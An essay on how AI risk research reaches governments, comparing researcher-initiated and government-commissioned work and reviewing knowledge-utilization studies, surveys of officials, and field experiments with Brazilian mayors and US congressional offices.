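# How AI risk research reaches policymakers: work that researchers push and work that governments commission

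## The two routes and what it means for research to change a decision

Research on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) covers questions such as whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, how people might lose control of a very capable system, and which rules would reduce either danger. Governments that want to regulate AI need answers, and few have the staff to find them alone. Ben Garfinkel directs GovAI, a London research organisation that studies how to govern AI. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), he calls expertise inside government bodies "uncomfortably scarce".

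Research reaches officials in two ways. On the supply-driven route, researchers choose the question, do the work and try to bring it to policymakers. On the demand-driven route, a government or legislature poses the question and commissions or employs people to answer it. The commissioner is the official or body that requests and receives the research. Whether either route changes what governments do is an old question. Since the 1970s, social scientists have studied when officials use research and when they ignore it. This field is called knowledge-utilization studies, and most of its vocabulary also applies to AI.

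### An essay and a tender

*AI 2027* is an example of supply-driven research. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, published the essay in 2025, although no official had asked for it. The essay predicted dire outcomes from AI development, and Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In July 2026 the group proposed delaying superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, until 2040. Researchers on the supply-driven route have no guarantee that policymakers will read their work, but Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the essay, told Axios that recommending what would actually be good makes sense "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

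The European Commission sought out research itself. Its AI Office has to enforce the EU's AI Act on companies that build general-purpose models, and in 2025 it put out a tender for help in assessing those models' risks, worth 9 million euros according to MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission*. The Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender notice splits the work into six lots, five of which each cover one kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and sociotechnical risks. Contractors on these five lots hold workshops with the AI Office to model the risk and set thresholds, and they build new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*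 that it would lead the group working on weapons. It will deliver threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

Few cases fit a single route as neatly as these two seem to, and even the tender fits less neatly on a closer look. SecureBio (2026), another member of the winning consortium, lists GovAI among its partners. GovAI is funded largely by philanthropy, naming Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy among its funders, and it sets its own research agenda. It spent 11.9 million dollars in 2025. That year it also handled a growing number of requests from governments and AI companies, and it seconded staff to Britain's technology ministry and to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. One of its researchers, Markus Anderljung, served as a vice-chair in drafting the EU's Code of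 Practice on how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. GovAI also spent part of 2025 forecasting how language models might raise the risk of epidemics, so some of the expertise the Commission is now buying probably grew out of work that donors paid for and researchers chose.

It therefore makes more sense to assign a route to each piece of work than to each organisation. GovAI's staff do supply-driven work when they decide to write an article and demand-driven work when the Commission orders a threat model from them. Work on one route can still lead to work on the other, as in California, where a commissioned report followed a bill that advocates had pushed.

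### Four models of how officials come to use research

Knowledge-utilization studies offer several explanations of why officials use some research and not the rest. *Knowledge in process?* (de Goede, Putters and colleagues, 2010), a study of Dutch local health policy, lists six, four of which cover most cases.

The knowledge-push model starts with the researcher. It predicts that good research will find its own way into policy, and that a study's validity, type and clarity decide how much officials use it. But quality is necessary, not sufficient, and the model doesn't specify who should carry a finding from the journal to the ministry. In a 1979 paper, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* covers in detail, Carol Weiss added a political objection. She thought policymaking bodies would hardly be receptive unless people already agreed that a condition was a pressing problem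 and had roughly settled what kinds of action were possible. In a variant of the model, researchers also package and promote their results, but officials still have no say in what they receive.

Demand pull starts with officials, who identify a problem, ask for a study, and use it because it meets a need they already have. This is the model behind most government research contracts, and Weiss called its expectations "wildly optimistic". She argued that many conditions must hold at once for a commissioned study to settle a decision. Someone must face a well-defined decision and have the authority to make it. The issue must depend at least partly on information, and the officials must know what information they lack. The findings must be clear, well supported and framed to fit the circumstances of the choice. They must also arrive while the decision is still open, be understood by the officials,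 and not conflict with strong political interests. Weiss did see commissioned studies occasionally change decisions, mostly narrow, low-level ones. But she was writing about American social science in the 1970s, and a test of whether an AI model will help with a pathogen is perhaps closer to an engineering measurement than to a study of schooling. That may make clear findings easier to get, but it doesn't solve the problems of timing or politics.

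According to the two-communities model, researchers and officials fail to connect because they belong to separate cultures. *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012), a review of the field by the American National Research Council, describes researchers as adding complexity, speaking in probabilities and being reluctant to treat a question as settled, while officials want a plain lesson that leads to action. The model predicts that officials will use more research when researchers write readable reports with specific recommendations, and when officials help to shape the research agenda. It seems right about why the two groups irritate each other, but it yields a long list of obstacles without showing which ones matter most. It also misses people who belong to both worlds, such as a GovAI researcher on secondment to a ministry, and does little to explain why some officials understand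 a study but reject it because their political allies do.

In the interaction model, research gets used through repeated contact between researchers and users, rather than by passing in a straight line from study to decision. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) predicts that the more sustained and intense this contact is, the more likely the research is to be used. It counts informal acquaintance, seats on committees and reports sent to non-academic organisations as contact. De Goede and colleagues prefer this model and list no shortcoming for it, which seems generous, because contact can result from agreement as well as cause use. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* points out that the Centre for Policy Studies, a British think tank, has written the same type of report for years but has far more influence when its friends in the Conservative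 Party are in government. An observer who counted meetings would credit contact for influence that owed much to the election result.

### Instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use

The models are meant to explain why officials use research. What counts as use is a separate question, and Weiss's 1979 paper distinguished seven meanings of the word. Later writers often reduce these to three: instrumental use (her problem-solving model), conceptual use (her enlightenment model) and symbolic use (her political and tactical models combined). Her other three models mostly concern how knowledge spreads.

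Instrumental use means that a finding changes a specific decision. The clearest example from the National Research Council is the census, whose results are used in a formula that sets the number of seats each US state holds in Congress. Such cases are rare. The Council estimated that programmes with evidence behind them made up less than 0.2% of US nonmilitary discretionary spending in fiscal 2011.

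In conceptual use, research changes how officials understand a problem without settling a specific decision. Weiss thought this was the usual kind of use. *Carrie Conaway recommends Research for policy's sake* describes her 1977 argument that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find its solution. The William T. Grant Foundation's *The Push and Pull of Research* gives an example from American school reform, drawing on interviews with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and media outlets about charter schools and merit pay for teachers. It found that when policymakers used research at all, they generally used it to define a problem, such as the failure of American schools, to which the solution then seemed obvious. No single study decided anything, but officials formed a general view from the findings that reached them. Weiss cautioned that wrong and oversimplified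 ideas spread the same way as sound ones, and suggested that the result could be "endarkenment".

Reading research does not by itself count as conceptual use. Landry and colleagues measure use on a ladder with six rungs: transmission, cognition (users have read and understood the work), reference, effort, influence and application. Vance evidently read *AI 2027*, but it is doubtful that the work got any higher on the ladder. In a 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat, which Slow Boring's *Politicians need to take AI progress seriously* analyzes, Vance spoke of AI chiefly as a source of productivity and pointed to bank tellers, whose numbers grew after cash machines arrived.

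Symbolic use is when officials cite research to justify or delay a decision they have already made on other grounds. A plausible example is the evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing centre in the Commerce Department, published in September 2025. President Trump's AI Action Plan had ordered CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick took the results as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, which was the administration's position before the tests. The tests may be sound, and accurate findings can still be used symbolically. Under a common jailbreaking technique, a trick to get past a model's safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests,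 compared with 8% for the American reference models. Using the same figures would be instrumental if an agency dropped DeepSeek because of them.

Researchers tend to resent symbolic use, but the National Research Council partly defends it. The Council argues that once officials argue from evidence, their opponents find it harder to ignore evidence, and science gains more room in the debate over time. It also warns that the kinds of use blur together in practice, and that officials themselves probably could not say which kind they were making.

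### Capture and irrelevance

Both routes can fail through capture or irrelevance. Capture happens when a funder, commissioner or company shapes the questions, findings or publication of research to serve its own interests. Research is irrelevant when it has no effect on the decision it bears on, because it arrives late, goes unread, doesn't fit the decision or is bypassed.

Critics often complain that the research researchers push to policymakers is irrelevant to them. *Bridging the gap on AI safety policy* describes an official with 15 minutes to read and two days to settle on advice, who gets little from a paper that reviews technical risks but skips the awkward parts of implementation. The paper divides government decision-making into eight stages, from identifying an issue to implementing a policy, and places most AI safety work in the first two, identifying and publicising an issue.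 The American school study found that intermediaries, the organisations and people who carry research to officials, did a great deal of pushing, but it found almost no sign that the research shaped decisions.

Asking for research does not guarantee a better result. Since 2003 Dutch law has required every municipality to write a health policy every four years and to base it on epidemiological research. According to de Goede and colleagues, the regional health services' reports on the population's health generally concluded that "something must be done" but gave less attention to what. Commissioned work can also arrive after politicians have had to decide, as in some of the British cases that Weiss took from the policy scholar David Donnison.

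Capture on the supply route tends to begin with the choice of topic. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that only 4% of papers from corporate AI labs deal with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medical and financial uses, or the companies' own legal liabilities. The figure for academic papers is 6%, which suggests neglect across the whole field more than corporate self-interest. Work on ethics and bias is better evidence of self-interest, since only academics still pursue it.

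A second worry is "information capture", in which companies overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for it in 2,664 public comments on 40 US government proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, and universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the worry about information capture. Their data don't cover private lobbying, so companies may still be persuading regulators that way.

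On the demand route, pressure is more likely to come from the commissioner. NIST lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among CAISI's duties. That duty gives the centre a reason to prefer some findings about American models to others, whether or not it ever acts on it. Weiss noticed a gentler form of pressure in the 1970s, in which agencies that fund a lot of research build up a constituency of academics who defend them when Congress reviews their budgets.

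Efforts to make research more relevant to policymakers can also lead to capture. Landry and colleagues expect externally funded research to be used more than university-funded research, because they assume that outside funders' expectations influence the researchers. Critics call this influence capture when it goes a little further. Advocates face a similar problem when governments have lost interest in AI safety. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* recommends proposals that also serve a government's other aims, such as using AI to support vaccine development, which could both promote growth and protect against engineered pathogens. The article says the overlap must be genuine, but advocates who want a hearing will be tempted to see overlap where there is none.

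### Five questions for every case

The same five questions, put to each case, make it possible to compare an unsolicited essay with a government laboratory.

1. **Who posed the question?** The answer settles the route. If a ministry asks for a follow-up to a paper that researchers wrote unprompted, the paper and the follow-up count separately.
2. **Who paid?** The payer and the person who chose the question are often different, as with GovAI's donors and its researchers.
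3. **Who controlled publication?** Researchers who can publish freely can embarrass a government. A commissioner that holds the results can bury them, or keep them back for good reasons. The Commission's private evaluation tools, for example, are harder for companies to train their models against, and also harder for outsiders to check.
4. **Which decision was open, and what in it changed?** An answer has to name something definite, such as a clause in a bill or the release of a model, and a difference between before and after. Citations are not enough. Tran and colleagues report a study by a researcher named Love of 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023, in which roughly two-thirds of the agencies' citations of public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court.
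5. **What would probably have happened without the research?**

The answers to the first four questions are usually in documents. Tender notices show who requested the research, accounts show who paid for it, and successive drafts of a law show what changed. The fifth question is the hardest because no document records what a government would have decided without the study.

*AI 2027* again shows how hard it is to tell whether research changed a decision. By July 2026, more than a year after the essay came out, Axios was describing the Trump administration as having just come round to the idea of AI safety. The essay may have helped, but the models had also become much more capable, other people had been making similar warnings, and a change of mood in Washington would have many causes in any case. A policy that matches earlier research is not by itself proof that the research influenced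 it. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter makes the same argument about regulatory capture, an argument that Tran and colleagues take up: a rule that matches what an industry wanted does not by itself prove that the industry brought it about.

Observers can overestimate or underestimate how much research influenced a decision. Love found that officials cite work that had no influence on them, while conceptual use can change an official's thinking so gradually that nobody cites the research. The National Research Council observes that a single decision-maker usually lacks the power to apply a finding alone, so an adviser may take a study seriously and then lose the argument to a treasury or a coalition partner. The people who know most about whether research changed a decision also have a stake in the answer, since research organisations report their influence to donors and officials like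 to appear guided by evidence.

Researchers can still get a partial answer by checking whether a provision was in a draft written before the research appeared, or whether the politician responsible had already promised it. It also helps to know whether other groups were pressing for the same thing and what comparable governments did without the research. Researchers can also ask officials what changed their minds, as much of the field has done. This method has limits. In the American school study, many interviewees said research evidence was important, but almost none of them could recall a case in which it had shaped their position.

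## What surveys of officials show about when research is used

Survey researchers ask officials how often they receive, read, cite or act on studies, rather than for a case in which research changed their minds. With enough answers, researchers can look for what the officials who use research most have in common. Most of these surveys cover health, education and social policy, and the largest took place before governments had much AI policy.

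### What set the heavy users apart

Réjean Landry, Moktar Lamari and Nabil Amara, of Laval University in Quebec, ran one of the field's standard surveys. In 2003 they published the answers of 833 officials in Canadian government agencies about their use of university research. They combined the answers into a score for how much each official used research, based on a version of the six-rung ladder for officials, which runs from receiving research to research influencing a decision. They sorted possible causes into several groups and used regression to estimate how the score changed with each cause while the others stayed constant.

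Four factors explained officials' use of research: their own effort in searching for it, their links with researchers, the adaptation of findings to suit users, and the organisation they worked in. The qualities of the research did not explain its use. Neither did a focus on users' needs, which is some evidence against the demand-pull model.

Part of this result is nearly true by definition, since officials who search harder for research will end up with more of it. Contact can also either cause an interest in research or result from it. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish the two, so some researchers have since turned to experiments.

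### Where researchers fall off the ladder

Two years earlier the same team had used the ladder to survey researchers. In January 1998 Landry and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 3,252 social scientists at 55 Canadian universities and got 1,229 usable replies. Respondents reported what had happened to their own research over the previous five years. Anyone who answered "sometimes", "usually" or "always" for a rung passed it, so the results count researchers, not individual findings.

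| Rung | What the researcher reported | Reached it | Fell at it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | Sent results to the practitioners concerned | 868 | 361 |
| Cognition | Practitioners read and understood the reports | 800 | 68 |
| Reference | Practitioners cited the work in their own documents | 630 | 170 |
| Effort | Practitioners tried to adopt the results | 534 | 96 |
| Influence | Results influenced practitioners' decisions | 460 | 74 |
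| Application | Results gave rise to applications | 412 | 48 |

The biggest loss came at the first stage, where 29% of the researchers did not send their work to practitioners. The next biggest came at citation, where 21% of those who had got that far dropped out. Landry and colleagues blame the early loss on cost. Canadian research councils reimbursed researchers more readily for reaching other scholars than for reaching officials, and outreach counted for little when researchers applied for their next grant.

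The shares reported for the higher stages of research use look too high. A third of all respondents said their work had led to applications, but other studies rarely find a decision that research changed. An answer of "sometimes" is a low bar, and researchers can't be sure whether an official understood a report.

Landry and colleagues also examined what distinguished researchers who passed each rung from those who did not. Nearly everything they measured helped researchers send their work out, including dissemination efforts, contacts with users and funding from outside the university. Most of these factors had less effect on the higher rungs. Contacts with users helped get the work read but made no measurable difference to citation, adoption or influence. External funding was associated with success on the first four rungs, though the association was statistically significant at the usual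 5% level only on the effort rung.

Users' receptiveness explained success on the first five rungs, more rungs than any other factor did. It also had the largest effect on whether researchers sent their work to users. A 10% rise in the receptiveness index went with a 5.5% rise in the likelihood of sending, compared with 1.3% or 1.4% for dissemination, contacts and adaptation. Landry and colleagues therefore advised governments to invest in officials' capacity to absorb research.

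That advice may well be right, but the index behind it is weak evidence. Researchers, not users, filled it in by agreeing or disagreeing with six statements. One was that their findings had reached users "at just the right moment to be used", and a researcher who agrees with that has nearly said that somebody used the work. Another was that the research took users' needs into account, which may be why the separate question about focus on users' needs explained nothing on any rung.

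### What 145 studies have in common

For *A systematic review of barriers to and facilitators of the use of evidence*, Oliver, Innvar and colleagues (2014) searched for studies from July 2000 to September 2012. They found 6,879 records, read 430 in full and kept 145, from more than 59 countries. They included only studies of decisions by state bodies, which ruled out doctors' choices about individual patients. They then counted how many studies reported each factor as a barrier or a help to using evidence.

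Poor access to research was the most common barrier to its use, reported in 63 studies. The next most common were unclear, irrelevant or unreliable findings (54), bad timing (42), officials' lack of research skills (26) and cost (25). The factors that helped were similar. Good access was the most common, reported in 65 studies, followed by collaboration in 49.

Oliver and colleagues' review agrees with the Canadian survey of officials about relationships but not about the research itself. Clarity and relevance rank high in the review, while the qualities of research explained nothing in the survey. The two may be measuring different things, since "the research wasn't relevant" is an easy and respectable answer when somebody asks what gets in the way. The review's counts can't show whether relevant research gets used more, because they tally mentions without weighting for the size of an effect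 or checking the quality of each study. Of the 145 studies, 109 reported people's perceptions, 14 offered documentary proof and 11 offered direct observation.

Oliver and colleagues were uneasy about how well the studies agreed. The same barriers kept turning up, though one would expect a health ministry in a poor country to face different obstacles from a prison service in a rich one. They suggest that the studies may have agreed because they used similar methods. Academics also wrote nearly all of the studies, and policymakers co-wrote three.

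### Officials who read research and officials who don't

Averages across thousands of officials hide large differences between them. For *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* (2016), Newman, Cherney and Head surveyed more than 2,000 Australian policy officials and interviewed 126 public servants. They found that some officials value and use academic research much more than others, and concluded that the two-communities picture may be "misleading and flawed". A picture of one "policy community" also leaves out the differences between politicians and civil servants. In *Revisiting The 'Two Communities' Metaphor of Research Utilisation*, a follow-up on the Australian data, Newman describes the officials who use academic research in their policy work as "a sizeable minority".

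In 2018, University of Oslo researchers ran a pilot survey of 277 staff at five Norwegian ministries and two agencies. The frequent users of research were senior and highly educated, and had often worked in research. Most respondents came across studies informally, by searching the internet or talking to colleagues. They said they cared a lot about sound methods, clear implications, Norwegian data and the researchers' reputation, but little about whether they had dealt with the researchers before.

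That last answer conflicts with the Canadian finding on links. Civil servants would also be expected to give it, since few would admit to trusting a study because they know its author. The sample was too small to compare ministries, though habits plainly varied. In one organisation three-quarters of respondents often used consultancy firms, and in several others nobody did.

The health policies that Dutch municipalities must write are a test of the demand-driven route at its most formal. *Looking for interaction* (de Goede, van Bon-Martens and colleagues, 2012) reports a survey completed by 173 of the officials who write these policies. The analysis excluded 18 of them, most of them new to the job, because they did not know the reports that their policies were supposed to rest on. Of the remaining 155, 17% said clearly that the research had led them to start new activities, and 91% said it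 had not led them to stop any. Conceptual use was more common, with 38% saying clearly that they understood the region's health problems better.

Officials who had taken part in the research at some stage reported more instrumental use and more symbolic use, although involvement explained only about 3% of the variation in symbolic use. When commissioners and researchers work closely together, a study may therefore be more likely both to change a policy and to serve somebody's existing purposes. The regional health services that produce the reports supplied the officials' names, and officials on bad terms with them may not have answered the survey, so actual use is probably lower than reported.

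### Why self-reports are weak evidence

*The Last 20 Years of Empirical Research on Government Utilization* (Nelson, Lindsay and Bozeman, 2023) reviews this work and makes eight recommendations, the first of which is to measure use better. Most studies ask officials what they did, but officials may struggle to remember which sources they used, or overstate their use of research to appear competent (Jørgensen, *What knowledge informs policy decisions?*). In the Norwegian pilot, symbolic use was the least commonly reported kind. It may be rare, or people may not like to report it.

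Nelson and colleagues also want researchers to agree on what they are measuring. The surveys above show the need for this, because they defined symbolic use differently. The Norwegian team meant that officials use research for support rather than insight. The Dutch survey counted officials as symbolic users if they used research to question existing policies or get personal ideas onto the agenda, which many people would call good practice. The Dutch team also had trouble measuring instrumental use. It asked whether research had led officials to start activities and whether it had led them to stop any, but the two sets of answers were so weakly related that the team dropped the second question from its main analysis.

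Another gap in this work is what happens after officials use research. Nelson and colleagues call for studies of the effects and warn that they are not always what officials or scholars would want. Oliver and colleagues found the same gap a decade earlier, when studies of how to get evidence into policy did not connect with studies of whether the policy then helped people. A high score on any of these scales therefore doesn't show that research led to better policy.

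### Matching reports to decisions

Danish researchers have tried to measure research use without asking officials. Jørgensen's method compares research publications with policy decisions. Coders check whether a decision deals with the same topic and target group as an earlier publication, and how strongly it follows or contradicts the publication's conclusions. If relevant research was available in time and the decision follows it, the method treats use as likely.

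*The differential impact of evidence types in policy decisions* (Jørgensen, 2024) gives an example. In 2015 a public research institute reported that a quarter of Danish eighth-graders were not ready for upper-secondary education. In 2017 the Ministry of Children and Education announced short courses for such pupils and gave the same proportion without mentioning the report. The study's coders counted this as a match. Counting citations would have missed it and most of the other matches, because only 31 in the whole dataset rested on a direct reference.

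Kelstrup and Jørgensen (2024), in *Explaining differences in research utilization in evidence-based government ministries*, applied the method to 588 publications and 571 decisions on schools and unemployment, with the decisions made from 2016 to 2021. A quarter of the publications matched a later decision (29% for the Ministry of Employment and 22% for the Ministry of Children and Education). These figures are probably high, because the team collected only research from organisations the ministries already knew and consulted.

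Research that a ministry had commissioned was about 10 percentage points more likely to match a decision than other research, after allowing for method, year and type of provider. This is the most direct comparison of the two routes in any of these studies. But some of the advantage may come from the coding, because the coders considered whether the ministry had commissioned a publication when they judged whether it matched a decision. A ministry may also commission a study of something it already plans to do, and symbolic use would then be counted as instrumental use.

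Kelstrup and Jørgensen's interviews explain more convincingly how research got into decisions. The Ministry of Employment adopted a formal evidence strategy in 2012 and, by the time of the research, had collected 607 studies on what helps unemployed people find work. It also agreed with the Ministry of Finance on how to count proven effects when estimating the cost of a reform. If good studies showed that a measure got people into jobs, its estimated cost fell, and politicians who chose it had more money left for other things. The education ministry had no comparable arrangement because the Ministry of Finance did not find its evidence persuasive. Teachers and other practitioners also had more influence there, and the ministry wanted to mend relations with them after a contested school reform in 2014.

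Even this arrangement did not demonstrably save money. Overall spending in Danish job centres stayed roughly constant while the evidence-based policies came in.

### What this means for each route

Judging by the Canadian ladder, researchers on the supply-driven route have the most control over the first step. Many AI policy groups have largely taken it already, since donors pay them to write for governments and meet officials. Further outreach then seems to help less, because contacts and briefings help get a paper read, but after that more depends on whether the reader is receptive. A group with limited time may do better to find the minority of officials who already use research than to polish a brief for everyone. Civil servants who have worked in research are probably among them, and secondments bring more such people into ministries.

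Commissioning makes research more likely to be used but far from guarantees it. The Danish ministries had commissioned 378 of the 588 publications, and only 147 of the 588, commissioned or not, matched a decision. Even if all 147 were commissioned, at least 61% of the commissioned work would have had no matching decision that coders could find, though some of the later studies had little time to influence one. The Danish budget rules also suggest that the question a ministry asks matters less than what it has agreed to do with the answer. The nearest equivalent in AI policy would be a rule that sets in advance what action must follow a given test result.

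Landry and colleagues noted a drawback of the demand-driven route in 2001. The more closely researchers tailor their work to one user, the harder it is to reuse for anyone else, and the more they depend on that user. A research group that has spent years building tools for a single regulator will have a lot to lose if the two fall out.

### Why AI may be different

Kelstrup and Jørgensen chose their two ministries because evidence was available and the parties broadly agreed on what policy was for. They don't expect strict evidence standards to increase the use of research where evidence is scarce and aims are disputed, and may not expect them to have any effect there. AI policy is closer to the second situation. Danish officials could accumulate studies of meetings between jobseekers and caseworkers over many years because the meetings stayed much the same. AI companies replace their models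 within months, so by the time a careful study appears, few people may still use the system it describes. Governments also disagree, with each other and internally, about whether to slow AI down or speed it up.

Where AI policy sits within government could also affect how much officials use research. The Oslo team reads earlier studies as showing that officials use research more in fields that directly affect people's lives, such as health, food and welfare, and that demand for it is lower in policy on industry, infrastructure and the economy. The American testing centre is in the Commerce Department, and Britain runs much of its AI policy from its technology ministry. But some AI evidence is closer to engineering than to social science, and Nelson and colleagues list the difference between social and physical science among the topics the field still has to study.

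The biggest difference with AI is probably who holds the evidence. The 2003 Canadian survey asked about university research, and the Danish sample consisted of work by government agencies, consultancies, research institutes, think tanks and universities. With frontier models, the companies that officials might want to regulate hold much of the best information, including training details, internal test results and records of how people use the products. The top barrier in Oliver and colleagues' review was poor access, which mostly meant that research did not reach officials. In AI it can mean that nobody outside the company has the data. Medicines regulators have a similar problem, but they can keep a drug off the market until its maker hands over the trial results, and few governments can do that with an AI model.

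The Canadian survey found that close links with experts are among the things that increase officials' use of research. In AI, such links are not plainly good, because the expert may work for the company whose model is under discussion. An official who reads that company's research, meets its staff and acts on what they say would score high on the ladder of research use, but a critic could fairly describe the same official as captured by the company.

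## Experiments that offered research to politicians and officials

A lottery can show whether contact with researchers leads officials to use research, which the surveys could not. If researchers choose at random which officials hear about a study, the two groups should otherwise differ only by chance. The officials who aren't chosen then show what would have happened without the research.

One team used a lottery to decide which Brazilian mayors to offer research, and another did the same with congressional offices in Washington. Both tested the supply-driven route, since the researchers approached the policymakers. A third team studied whether US cities kept using measures that they had agreed to test themselves, which is closer to the demand-driven route.

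### What Brazilian officials would pay for a study

Brazil has 5,570 municipalities, and each elects a mayor with wide powers over local schools, health care and spending. Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran the experiments in *How Research Affects Policy* with the National Confederation of Municipalities, a nonpartisan body that represents local governments and runs conferences for them.

At 14 of these conferences in 2017 and 2018, the team recruited 764 officials, about half of them mayors, from 579 municipalities. Each official spent half an hour alone with a tablet in a session about early childhood development programmes. Other researchers had already tested these programmes in randomised trials in Jamaica (130 participants), Michigan (123), Colombia (1,420) and across the United States (4,667). The officials first estimated how much such a programme would improve children's cognitive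 skills in their own municipality.

The officials then received 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could give some up to see the result of one study, knowing only where it took place and how many people took part. Each official stated the most tickets they would give up, and the tablet drew a number at random. If the number was below the official's limit, the official gave up that many tickets and saw the result. Officials had reason to answer honestly, because understating their limit could mean missing a result they wanted, and overstating it could mean giving up more tickets than the result was worth to them. The number drawn was usually zero, so 80 to 90% of officials saw the result whatever they had bid, and the researchers could also observe how the less keen ones reacted.

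Officials bid 45 tickets on average, which the team valued at about 36 dollars, or less than 1% of a mayor's monthly wage. Almost everyone bid something. They bid 9% more for the larger studies but, to the researchers' surprise, no more for studies from Colombia and Jamaica than for American ones. Officials whose municipalities had already run such a programme bid more.

After seeing a result, officials estimated the effect again. Hjort and colleagues describe the change with a simple formula:

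new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × study result

Here w is the weight the official gives the study. A perfectly rational learner would raise w for a more precise study and lower it if already confident in the old estimate. On average, w was about one-third, so an official who expected a gain of 0.4 standard deviations (a measure of how spread out children's scores are) and then read a result of 0.1 would revise the estimate to about 0.3.

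Individual officials varied a great deal. Some 28% did not change their estimate, and 15% moved away from the study's result. Rounding probably explains some of this, because the tablet accepted answers only in steps of 0.1. The team found little sign that officials resisted bad news or results that contradicted them, but officials underrated sample size. The Colombian study was 11 times as large as the Jamaican one, so on the team's assumptions the ratio of w to 1 − w should have been 11 times as high, but it was 1.8 times as high.

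These experiments show that politicians can be curious enough about research to give up a lottery ticket for it, and that they will change their minds in response, at least for a few minutes. The experiments don't show whether politicians would spend public money on research or act on it.

### Inviting a mayor and persuading one

The team's other experiment measured whether mayors acted on research. In October and November 2016, before the new mayoral terms began, the confederation held a convention in Brasília. Hjort and colleagues randomly chose 881 of the 1,818 mayors attending and invited them, by email and text message, to a 45-minute session on raising local tax revenue. They did not invite the other 937. At the session, a Brazilian instructor explained that cities can send taxpayers reminder letters and presented trials of such letters. In Peru, for instance, a simple letter had raised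 compliance by 10%, and a letter adding that most people pay on time had raised it by 20%. Those who came received a printed summary.

Between 15 and 24 months later, callers who did not know which mayors had received invitations phoned the municipalities and reached at least one official in 81% of them. Just under 32% of the uninvited municipalities were sending reminders of some kind.

The researchers could control who received an invitation but not who turned up. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came, and younger and college-educated mayors were likelier to come. A comparison of mayors who attended with mayors who stayed away would therefore mix the effect of the session with the effect of being the sort of mayor who goes to one. The fair comparison is between everyone with an invitation and everyone without one, and it gives a difference in adoption of about 4 percentage points. Since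 the invitation can have worked almost only through the mayors who came, dividing by their share gives the effect of attending:

4 points ÷ 0.38 ≈ 10 points

The paper's headline figure is this larger one, an increase of 10.3 percentage points, or a third of the uninvited municipalities' rate. The division assumes that the invitation had no effect on mayors who stayed away. That is nearly right, although the team later emailed them a link to the summary and a few clicked on it.

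Researchers planning a campaign of briefings should expect an effect close to the smaller figure. Inviting 881 mayors led to roughly 35 extra municipalities sending reminders. The 10-point figure describes mayors who were willing to attend a 45-minute session during a busy convention, and the experiment can't show how the session would have affected the rest.

The estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error is 5.3 points, so the data are consistent with anything from no effect to an effect of about 20 points. The result is similar whether the mayor or the finance staff answered the phone, which makes it less likely that mayors were just telling the callers what they wanted to hear.

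It is less clear that the research itself was persuasive. Officials in municipalities whose mayors attended gave estimates of the letters' effect that were about 20% closer to the figure from the session. This was true even of tax staff who had not been in the room, so the information evidently spread. But Hjort and colleagues concede that a plain recommendation without evidence might have worked as well. They also had no data on whether the municipalities collected more tax.

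The researchers chose the policy only after surveys and focus groups with 60 mayors, who were worried about their budgets. Although the researchers initiated the work, they fitted it closely to what the mayors wanted.

### Researchers in congressional offices

Legislators are harder to study because none of them decides policy alone. In *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, Crowley, Scott and colleagues tested the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme they ran on child and family policy, by randomly assigning 96 US congressional offices and 226 researchers.

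Programme staff emailed each participating office to ask for a meeting, where they discussed its priorities and the evidence it needed. They then matched the office with a team of researchers they had trained in how Congress works and what the lobbying rules allow. After meeting the researchers, offices could ask for briefings, fact sheets, testimony or comments on draft bills. An earlier pilot with ten offices had produced 79 such requests, according to *Shifting the paradigm of research-to-policy impact*. In the comparison group, offices received publicly available research material, and researchers received a standard course on policy engagement.

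The main outcome was the wording of bills. In the six months after the programme began in April 2019, the offices introduced 2,029 pieces of legislation, of which 405 dealt with children and families. Coders searched these 405 for signs of research, such as statistical results, references to studies or calls for new ones, and found them in 108. Relative to the comparison group, 23.3% more offices in the programme introduced a bill with research wording, and 20.8% fewer introduced a bill without it. The two groups were equally likely to introduce family bills, so the programme seems to have changed how offices wrote these bills.

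A co-designer of the trial overstated the finding in Social Science Space's *Connecting legislators and researchers leads to policies based on scientific evidence* (2024), reporting it as 23% more *bills*, when the paper counts offices. The article's title also claims an effect on policies, but Crowley and colleagues measured what members of Congress introduced, and most bills never get a vote.

Even the wording of bills is hard to interpret. A bill that orders a study counts as using research, but the study may be a way to postpone a decision. An office might add a citation to a bill it had already settled on, which would be symbolic use. The team's survey of congressional staff suggests that the effect was mainly conceptual. Staff in the programme's offices reported valuing research as a way of understanding issues 7% more than the comparison group did, but they valued it no more as a basis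 for particular policies (instrumental use) or to argue for a position.

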